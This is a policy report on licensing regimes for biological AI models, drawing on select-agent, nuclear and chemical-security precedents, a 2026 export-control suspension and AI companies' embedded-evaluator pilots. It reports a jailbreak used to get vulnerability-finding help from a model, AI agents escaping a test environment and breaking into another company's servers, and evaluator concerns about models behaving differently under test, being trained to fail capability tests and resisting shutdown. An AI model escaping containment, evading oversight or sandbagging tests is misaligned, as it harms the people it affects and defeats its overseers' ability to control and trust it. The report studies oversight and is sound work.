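*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known attempt to measure the harm to science. It examines published research on anthrax and Ebola virus before and after the two laws that created most of the current restrictions, counting papers, authors and newcomers to the field and recording which organizations worked together.

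Research on both pathogens grew after 2002 and more organizations took part, so the laws did not drive scientists away. But the research became much less efficient. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that the number of anthrax papers per $1 million of funding fell from 17 to 3, so the average cost of a paper rose from about $59,000 to $333,000. For select agent research more generally, CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* puts the increase at roughly two- to fivefold.

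The rules probably caused only part of this increase. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the government put far more money into biodefense, and laboratories needed time to hire people, construct buildings and produce results, so papers per dollar would probably have fallen for a while under the old rules too. Paper counts are also a crude measure of research, since one useful vaccine trial may be worth more than a dozen minor studies.

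APHIS acknowledges that very few laboratories can afford to work with select agents, because of the buildings and containment the rules require. It says researchers had trouble paying for laboratories suitable for studying the fungus that causes Valley fever until the government took it off the list in 2012, and that research has since gone ahead. It adds that few couriers will carry select agents, and that high shipping prices have discouraged laboratories from sharing samples. APHIS made these points while proposing to remove five more agents from the list, so it had reason to emphasize the costs, and it gave no dollar estimate of them.

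Laboratories also spend time on paperwork. The Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 changes to registrations in 2024, about four per institution. More than half revised the description of a laboratory's work. New applicants can wait years. One of the seven institutions that the program approved in 2024 had applied in 2019, and another applicant from 2019 gave up. The applicants may have caused some of the delay themselves, since a laboratory has to pass an inspection before it can register.

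These costs could also make the public less safe. As *Pathogen Security* recounts, Casadevall and Relman proposed that the rules might slow research on defenses against dangerous pathogens and leave society more vulnerable to them. A license that tripled the price of the prediction company's answers could have the same effect if vaccine makers then asked fewer questions.

### Who leaves

The number of institutions registered with the select agent program fell 21%, from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024. New registrants replaced fewer than half of the institutions that withdrew. The table shows which kinds of institution were registered at the end of 2024 and how many had approval to work in two kinds of secure laboratory.

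| Type of institution | Registered | Share of total | High containment | Maximum containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 82 | 36% | 69 | 2 |
| State and local government | 66 | 29% | 65 | 0 |
| Companies | 39 | 17% | 16 | 0 |
| Federal government | 31 | 13% | 20 | 5 |
| Private nonprofits | 12 | 5% | 11 | 1 |

The Federal Select Agent Program says these shares have been consistent since 2015, so companies have apparently left the program at about the same rate as everyone else. However, only 41% of registered companies have approval for high containment, compared with 84% of universities. This may be because high-containment laboratories are expensive, or because companies do different work.

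The overall decline doesn't prove that the rules drove institutions out. A laboratory may withdraw because a project has ended or a scientist has retired. The number may also fall again for a reason unrelated to cost. Three species of *Brucella*, the agents most often registered with the CDC, were removed from the list in January 2025, so laboratories that held no other listed agents no longer need to register.

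It is also unclear how small companies have fared. APHIS's estimate that less than 4% of the companies in the affected industries were small rests on figures that can't be right. It classed all 28,291 veterinary businesses as large, meaning that each took in at least $8 million a year, but their combined receipts of $42.1 billion average about $1.5 million per business. An AI regulator that made the same mistake could conclude that its rules would hardly affect small developers.

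Ownership of nuclear plants has become more concentrated, mainly because states opened their electricity markets. Between 1998 and 2002, independent companies bought more than 300 power stations, most of which were not nuclear and needed no NRC license. After the sales, three companies controlled about a third of American nuclear capacity.

Regulation is also only one reason so few companies build new reactors. The last orders of that era came in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island led the NRC to tighten its rules. Benson finds that the regulatory burden had already been growing since about 1970. Companies tried again in the 2000s and had applied to build 28 reactors by 2010, but Longstreth and colleagues report that construction started on only four. A recession had slowed the growth in demand for electricity, and cheap shale gas had lowered electricity prices. Gas plants were also faster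 to build and less risky. The few companies that went ahead with reactors had to find skilled workers and suppliers in an industry that had built almost nothing for decades.

A nuclear plant costs so much to build that the effect of licensing costs can be hard to separate from the effect of other costs. Many biological AI models cost far less. Almost any license would cost more than a protein model that took $10,000 to train, so if small developers left the market, it would be much clearer that licensing was the reason.

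### The same bill for unequal companies

Suppose an AI license costs each operator $5 million a year. Of this, $1.7 million pays for the regulator, as in the earlier estimate for six companies, and the rest pays for customer checks, secure computers and outside testing. The table compares this cost with the research spending of four hypothetical operators.

| Operator | Research spending per year | License cost as a share of research spending |
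|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI laboratory | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| The prediction company | $50 million | 10% |
| Small biology company | $5 million | 100% |
| University group | $1 million | 500% |

The cost would barely affect the general-purpose AI laboratory. The prediction company could probably raise its prices, but the small company and the university group would have to stop offering their models. Some of their customers would switch to the two remaining providers, and others would download an unlicensed model. Because the AI laboratory could bear the cost more easily, it could then enter the prediction company's market, even if it knew less about viruses.

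If only licensed companies could run good models, the loss would be large relative to the number of university researchers excluded. University groups often try ideas that don't yet have a market, and they can check a company's claims without being its customer or competitor. Without them, the regulator would have fewer independent experts to call on.

### Ways to keep smaller developers

Exempting small operators makes little sense for dangerous models, though it would be the simplest remedy. The select agent rules exempt small amounts of toxin because a small amount can hurt only a limited number of people, but a small company's prediction about a virus can do as much harm as a large company's. A customer refused by a large company could also go to an exempt small one.

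Tiered requirements that rise with the danger would be better, as in the two-stage rule suggested earlier. They would spare most small developers, but not those with dangerous models. The regulator would also have to move models down a tier when evidence showed they were safer than it had thought. Otherwise the list would keep growing, and useful research would wait for years, as research on Valley fever did.

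*Scaled fees.* The NRC already has something like scaled fees. In 2024, Congress told it to charge less for reviewing advanced reactors, and its 2025 rate was $148 per staff hour, less than half the normal rate. A 10,000-hour review would cost a startup about $1.5 million instead of about $3 million or more. Congress also authorized grants to help with licensing costs. Longstreth and colleagues would go further and eliminate application fees, although they concede fees can discourage frivolous applications.

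Lower fees would help less with an AI license, because safeguards make up most of the cost in the example. Even if the government paid the regulator's entire $1.7 million share, the small biology company would still pay $3.3 million for the license, or 66% of its research spending. The discount should not come with fewer inspections. Longstreth and colleagues point out that a startup facing bankruptcy has reason to take larger risks to get a demonstration working. A struggling AI company might likewise accept a customer it would have refused a year earlier.

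A licensed host could run models for many developers, who would share the cost. The host would verify customers, keep the query records and guard the weights. If looking after more models raised the bill from $5 million to $10 million, 50 developers could split it for $200,000 each. A university group with $1 million could afford this with help from a grant.

The select agent program provides a rough precedent. Only eight registered institutions have maximum-containment laboratories, and none is a company. A company that wants to test a vaccine against live Ebola virus in the United States has to work with one of the eight. This limits how much research can take place but also spares the company from building a laboratory that few could afford.

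A shared host would have serious weaknesses. Someone who broke into it could steal 50 models at once, and a fault in its customer checks would affect all of them. Developers would also worry that a large AI company acting as host could learn from its rivals' models and customers, so a national laboratory or a nonprofit would be a better choice. Anyone at the university who could still download the weights would need a background check, so a group would save the most by giving up its own copies.

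### Are a few companies easier to inspect?

Some loss of competition might seem acceptable if it made the remaining companies easier to watch. The six companies in the earlier estimate would need 12 resident inspectors, while 60 companies would need 120. A regulator that can't find enough people who understand both AI and virology would have good reason to prefer fewer companies.

But the work depends partly on how many models and customers there are, and mergers don't necessarily reduce either. When a few companies bought up reactors, the NRC still had to keep inspectors at every plant. It's also uncertain whether larger owners do a better job. Davis and Wolfram found some evidence that consolidation increased the reactors' output, but consolidation explained very little of the total increase, and the benefit may not extend to safety.

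With very few licensees, the regulator would also have little to compare them with. If one of 60 companies refused far fewer customers than similar companies did, inspectors would know to investigate it, but with only two companies they might not be able to tell which one was unusual. The earlier examples of revocation also suggest that a company without competitors is hard to close.

Shared hosting could give regulators much of the convenience of having few licensees without reducing the number of developers. Inspectors would concentrate on a few hosts and could compare how dozens of models were used on each. The government would need at least three hosts, each with enough spare capacity to take over another's models, so that it could shut one down and still have two to compare. That capacity would sit idle most of the time, and developers or taxpayers would pay for it.

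## Case reports of licenses that failed, lapsed or were suspended

Investigations of individual cases sometimes show why a regulator misses a problem or hesitates to act on one, because investigators read the internal messages and ask inspectors what they knew. Inspection and penalty counts don't include those reasons.

### Davis-Besse

The cooling water at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Tubes that passed through the steel lid of the reactor vessel cracked, and the leaking acid corroded the lid. In March 2002, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water at that spot, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed,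 the reactor core would probably have melted.

The NRC's resident inspectors knew about acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with the same material, and one of them was shown pictures of rust on the lid during a shutdown in 2000. They did not realize what these signs could mean, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood them. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" in the years when the corrosion was probably spreading, so it inspected the plant less.

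In August 2001, after another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March, when it already planned to stop its reactor for refueling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but never issued it. Instead, they agreed to let the company run the reactor until February 16.

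The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The commissioners rejected both findings. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that waiting posed no significant safety concern. The cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted, and nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion. He conceded only that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and understood the company's temporary precautions better.

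Meserve's defense doesn't show that the decision was sound, though his point about hindsight was fair. GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so it used guidance written for license amendments. The agency underestimated the risk, and even its estimate exceeded the level it normally accepts. It did not publish a rationale for more than a year.

In a 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, FirstEnergy accepted responsibility for false statements that its employees had knowingly made to the NRC while seeking the delay, and it paid $28 million. The company's own investigation had found that the cavity took years to form, but another analysis, which it commissioned for a dispute with its insurer, suggested that the cavity could have formed in a few weeks. If so, much of the damage could have happened during the seven weeks the NRC had allowed. The NRC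 learned of this analysis from its resident inspectors in 2007.

The plant stayed closed for two years. That would have cost about $900 million in lost profit, at half of Davis and Wolfram's estimate for a plant with two reactors. FirstEnergy had taken that risk to avoid a much shorter shutdown.

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* made 51 recommendations in September 2002. The agency trained inspectors to recognize corrosion and required more thorough examinations of reactor lids. But it disagreed with GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. An AI license could avoid this dispute by stating in advance that if the prediction company missed the deadline for a safety test, it would have to stop answering questions about dangerous pathogens until it passed. The company, not the regulator, would then have the burden of proof on whether an extension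 was safe.

### Texas A&M

In February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University was exposed to *Brucella* while cleaning a chamber used to infect animals with airborne bacteria. She became ill, and doctors diagnosed the infection that April. The select agent rules required the university to report this immediately, but it did not tell the CDC for a year.

The Sunshine Project, a small group in Austin that monitored biodefense research, discovered the infection by requesting records under Texas law. The university reported it to the CDC in April 2007, while the group was seeking those records. The group then learned that blood tests of three other workers had shown signs of exposure to Q fever, another select agent. The university had not reported those results either.

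The CDC suspended all the university's select agent work on June 30, 2007, and sent a team to investigate. The inspectors found that unapproved people had had access to select agents, vials were missing and the university had run experiments without the necessary approval. In 2008, the university agreed to pay $1 million, equal to two maximum fines for an institution at that time.

The CDC acted within about three months of learning about the failures, but it depended on the university to report them. The outside group could fill this gap only because Texas A&M is a public university and must answer records requests. The prediction company would not have to answer such requests, so keeping a copy of its query records outside the company, as suggested for the draft license, would matter more. So would protecting employees who contact the regulator.

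### Dugway Proving Ground

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, grew anthrax and killed it with radiation so that other laboratories could use it to develop tests and detectors. Dead anthrax is not a select agent, so the recipients did not need to register or take the precautions required for live anthrax. In May 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland found that a sample it had received contained live anthrax.

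A Defense Department review that July reported live spores in 17 of 33 batches that Dugway had stored as dead. The shipments went back more than a decade. Nearly 200 laboratories, in every state and several foreign countries, had received suspect material directly or through another laboratory. Some workers took antibiotics as a precaution, but nobody became ill.

Dugway had tested its batches for survivors, but the tests were not good enough, and scientists had not agreed on how much radiation to use or how to check that it had worked. An inspector reading the paperwork would have seen that the batches had passed. A later Army investigation also criticized the site's leaders for being complacent about safety. In September 2015, the Army secretary halted work with dangerous agents at nine Defense Department laboratories while they reviewed their procedures. The select agent rules have required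 validated inactivation procedures since 2017.

An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake by removing dangerous data from a model, testing it once and releasing it as harmless. Further training could restore some of the danger, as it did with Evo 2.

### Fort Detrick

The Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, in Maryland, studies Ebola virus and other select agents in maximum-containment laboratories. In May 2018, a flood damaged the steam plant that sterilized the laboratories' wastewater. The institute switched to a chemical system, but in June 2019 CDC inspectors found mechanical problems, leaks and staff who were not following procedures. The CDC suspended the institute's registration in July. The Army said no dangerous material had been found outside the laboratories.

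The institute resumed some of its work in November 2019 and returned to full operation at the end of March 2020. This is the clearest example here of a suspension working as intended, because the CDC found a problem, stopped the work before anyone was known to have been harmed, and let it resume in stages. The institute is one of the country's most important biodefense laboratories, so the case also shows that a regulator will sometimes suspend a licensee that is hard to replace.

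There are two reasons for caution. The institute had relied on its replacement system for about a year before the suspension, so earlier inspections may have missed the problem. The prediction company would also probably fight harder to stay open than the Army did, because it would lose customers while closed and the Army did not. The staged return would still be a useful model. A regulator could let the company resume answering questions about harmless proteins months before it allowed questions about dangerous viruses.

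### A security program that expired

Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which were not strictly a license, facilities that held certain dangerous chemicals had to report them, and high-risk facilities also had to carry out a government-approved security plan. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) inspected the sites, and facilities had to vet prospective employees for links to terrorism. The program covered about 3,300 high-risk sites, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards' expiry means rules will not be enforced*.

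Congress had given CFATS, the federal chemical security program, an expiry date. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate before the August break, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). CISA's authority under the program ended on July 28, so the agency could no longer inspect sites, require reports or enforce security plans. The roughly 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary program, and one of them, a union official, doubted that they would all keep their jobs if the lapse lasted more than a few months (Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*).

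Congress does not appear to have restored the program. In September 2025, more than two years after the program expired, CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* still carried the notice of its expiry, and a GAO report on the chemical industry describes the program in the past tense.

The program could lapse without the regulator or the companies doing anything wrong. Much of the industry wanted it to continue, and so did almost everyone in the House. It's hard to say how much security has suffered, because the lapse also ended the inspections that would have shown it. Many companies may have kept their fences and guards, but they have less reason to replace equipment when it wears out.

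A similar lapse would be worse for AI. Inspectors could return to a chemical site after a few years and require it to lock up its tanks again. But if the prediction company's license conditions expired for a month, the company could legally release its model for anyone to download, and a new law could not undo that. Congress could still set a date for reviewing an AI law, but the conditions should remain in force until it votes to change or repeal them.

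### The export controls of June 2026

The closest the United States has come to suspending an AI license is a case that involved no license and began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

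On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to two of its AI models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order applied "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everybody.

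The letter cited export laws but did not explain the danger, and the two sides have given different accounts of it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's version from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The company, which had a strong interest in the result, later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the code from Amazon's report.

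In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that other departments had not formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Outsiders can't judge who was right about the danger without seeing the evaluation.

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, a second letter allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 again and exempted foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. On June 30, Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and both models were available again the next day. In his final letter, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity (Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models,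 restoration begins tomorrow*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests.

Lutnick partly explained the decision to lift the controls by listing the company's promises, so the complaint in *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) that the administration never explained it is a little too strong. But Lutnick did not publish a standard for what another company would have to do to avoid the same order or get one lifted.

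### A suspension without a license

The table compares the June order with a suspension under the two licensing regimes.

| | Select agent and nuclear licenses | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Published in advance | Export laws cited, with no specific danger described |
| Start | Can be immediate | Immediate |
| Way to challenge it | An appeal or hearing set out in the rules | Negotiation, plus a customer's lawsuit |
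| Publicity | Varies, and select agent details are often secret | Confidential letter, published by Bloomberg four days later |
| Time until full restoration | About eight months at Fort Detrick | 19 days |

The main difference was that the June order had no published rule that Anthropic could be said to have broken and no set procedure for contesting the decision. These were bigger differences than speed or secrecy. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what evidence he had used, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem and what would get the order lifted. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains 12 such questions. Licensing rules would normally answer several of them in advance.

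The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had long said in its own advisory opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user never sees the model's weights or source code, and calls the department's reading "a considerable stretch". The government could reply that users can train a rival model on the answers they collect, but the essay expresses doubt that this is enough.

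Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, so no court decided whether the suspension was lawful. Any short suspension can end before a judge rules on it. An AI license should guarantee a hearing within days and let it continue after the suspension ends, so that the ruling can guide the next case.

The order affected other companies too. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration reportedly approved a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the threat of export controls had made a voluntary process compulsory in practice. Kessler came close to agreeing when he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they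 did not follow the process.

The June 2026 case is important evidence that a government would shut down a valuable AI product. Commerce did so three days after the product's release, against Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies. But Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. A regulator may still be unwilling to act against a company with friends in the White House.

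The shutdown was also broader than the order required, because Anthropic didn't know who its users were. Under the draft license, the prediction company would already have verified its customers, so a regulator could cut off a doubtful group without stopping work at every vaccine maker. That would make a suspension less disruptive and easier to impose.

### Detection, will and law

The CDC did not know about the infections at Texas A&M or the live anthrax from Dugway, so larger fines would have helped only if they had led the laboratories to look harder or report sooner. Better tests, whistleblower protection and independent records would have addressed the problem more directly.

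Davis-Besse is harder to classify. Missing the corrosion was a failure of detection, because inspectors saw the signs but did not understand them. The staff had already drafted a shutdown order, so the extra seven weeks look more like a failure of will, though the commissioners deny this. More inspectors might have found the corrosion, but the NRC would still have had to decide how much doubt is enough to close a plant.

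The chemical program failed because its legal authority expired. With the June 2026 order, officials were willing to act but used a law that may not have allowed it. A new AI statute could fix both problems fairly easily by having no expiry date and stating when the regulator may suspend a company. It could not guarantee that inspectors would notice hazards like the rusty lid.

These cases can't show how often licensing works or fails, because investigators rarely write about uneventful years. They also don't show which kind of failure is most common. A regulator that backs down from enforcing its rules usually leaves memos, and the expiry of a law is public. But if a laboratory hides an infection and nobody asks for the records, there is no case to report, so failures of detection are probably more common than these examples suggest.

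## Voluntary trials of outside evaluators and vetted access at AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators are the closest thing AI has to a nuclear plant's resident inspectors, but no law gives them a right to be there. AI companies have also begun to vet customers who want fuller answers about biology. Government agencies have tested models by agreement with their developers.

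### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Outsiders have usually tested AI models near the end of development. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of its models before release. Subjects tested for GPT-5 included cyberattacks, deception and planning laboratory work.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, thinks such tests come too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious harm while its developer is using it internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors every use of it. And a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

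An evaluator who received only a copy of the prediction company's model would learn nothing about how it chose its customers.

Apollo Research also wants outsiders to examine how a company trained its model, including intermediate versions, data, reward signals and how the company responded to warning signs. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety group. A model might resist being shut down less often in a test because its developer trained it to do well on that test, and outsiders could learn this only from the training records. The prediction company could train its model to fail a test for dangerous abilities, so an inspector would need the training records to trust a low score.

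### A three-week pilot

OpenAI had already tried a small version of embedded evaluation. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack.

The same nonprofits each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 to study the system that monitors its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

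The evaluators found several new weaknesses in about three weeks. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected safeguards in live use, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. This is good evidence that a very small team with deep access can find problems a company has missed. It also shows that such a team can finish its work without knowing whether the company has fixed them.

The public learned much less than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, but the nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

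### The September promises

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in an essay on September 12. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to his company's internal systems.

Later in September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. This last commitment is much weaker than Altman's promise, because a company could arguably meet it by hiring an auditor to read its written procedures.

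Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator within a week of Amodei's essay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, will test models and their safeguards. Faculty's staff can report incidents and will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

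Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. For Anthropic, that averages at least $200 million a year, or at least 20 times the estimated cost of the 25-person regulator described earlier, which would oversee six companies. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to close inspection at the largest companies, though a company the size of the prediction company could not spend nearly as much.

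Accenture's independence is a bigger problem. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation work, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter about what evaluators need to be independent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter said evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition.

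Anthropic also chose Accenture and pays it directly, the kind of arrangement that led to false reports in Gujarat. Anthropic seems to accept that such arrangements are a problem, since it says that money for evaluators should eventually come from a pooled fund or the government. It has also discussed a pilot with METR, in which METR would cover its own costs.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A ban on payments would therefore not remove every conflict of interest. Because the field has so few experts, a regulator might have to accept evaluators who know people at the company and require them to disclose those ties.

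### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their tasks:

- *Apollo Research* will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- *METR* will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It also plans to test the company's monitoring again.
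- *Transluce* will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training.
- *Goodfire* will study what happens inside models as they train. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

Apollo Research will send six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If each of them can do 1,000 hours of direct inspection a year, as assumed earlier for AI inspectors, the team will provide about 2,000 hours. Before the 2026 cuts, the NRC spent almost exactly that many hours a year on basic inspections at a two-reactor site. But Apollo's team will work on four questions, while the NRC's inspections covered the whole plant.

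None of the four organizations is assigned to check how OpenAI vets its customers. The first phase covers models that might misbehave during training or internal use, which is a sensible priority after the Hugging Face attack. A scientific predictor takes no actions, so it would be more useful for an assessor to inspect customer files and apply for access under a false identity. The trials show that outsiders can examine a company's most sensitive systems, but they have not yet tested customer vetting, the license condition that matters most to the prediction company.

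### What the assessors can see and say

OpenAI's assessors can use some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because it cannot technically provide it, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad.

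The limits on conversations are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can meet, though Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

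Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information from them, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Suppose an engineer at the prediction company told an assessor that a sales manager had ordered her to approve a doubtful customer. Under these rules, the assessor could publish the claim only if the company confirmed it or other evidence supported it. This protects the manager from a false accusation. But if the order was spoken, there may be no other evidence, and the public would learn only that the company had declined to confirm something.

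The table compares these arrangements with a resident inspector's position.

| | NRC resident inspector | Accenture at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Law and license | Agreement | Agreement |
| Who pays | NRC, mostly from companies' fees | Anthropic | METR takes no AI company money |
| Who chooses the assessor | NRC | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Publication | NRC decides | No settled standard | Assessors decide, after OpenAI's redactions |
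| Power to stop work | NRC can order a shutdown | None announced | None announced |

The last row may matter less than it seems to, because a resident inspector cannot close a plant alone either, and at Davis-Besse the NRC's managers chose not to order a shutdown. But the inspector works for an agency that could close the plant the same day. If Apollo found something dangerous in its second month, it would have to persuade OpenAI to stop. If that failed, it could only publish a redacted report.

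The right of entry is probably the most important difference, because the others depend on it. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to avoid disputes over payment, redactions or access to staff. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

### The case for starting small

OpenAI replied to its critics that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to meet more employees. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed it as a voluntary step by OpenAI but concluded that it fell well short of Altman's promise.

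Companies have a serious reason to be cautious, because evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. METR, for example, has worked on incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The prediction company would also worry that its query records might contain ideas for a weapon.

These reasons support controlling what evaluators take away more than limiting what they see. OpenAI's summer pilot used supervised visits and devices that stayed in the building. A license could combine such precautions with wide access and criminal penalties for leaks. Apollo Research already tries to share sensitive information with as few people as practical, and it bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

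Apollo has two main demands. It wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide. It also wants them to be free to explain publicly what they could not check, which it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI has largely granted the second demand but not the first. The terms have improved in one respect since the summer, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. Apollo can now tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions.

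A fuller disclosure rule would help regulators compare companies. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, notes that disclosure practices differ among developers, outside evaluators and public agencies, and proposes principles for all of them. A license could require companies to disclose information in a set format based on such principles, including a list of every request they refused.

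Better access would not make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that researchers often can't tell much from test results about how a model will behave outside the test settings. This is another reason for a license to rely partly on conditions that an inspector can check directly.

### The dismissed researchers

The limits on talking to staff became more contentious because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

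*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

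The three fired researchers published a letter saying that they had acted within OpenAI's norms and that their former colleagues were afraid to speak. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the letter also said that board members and senior executives had known about their outside communications. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email, and the letter said she had told an executive about it.

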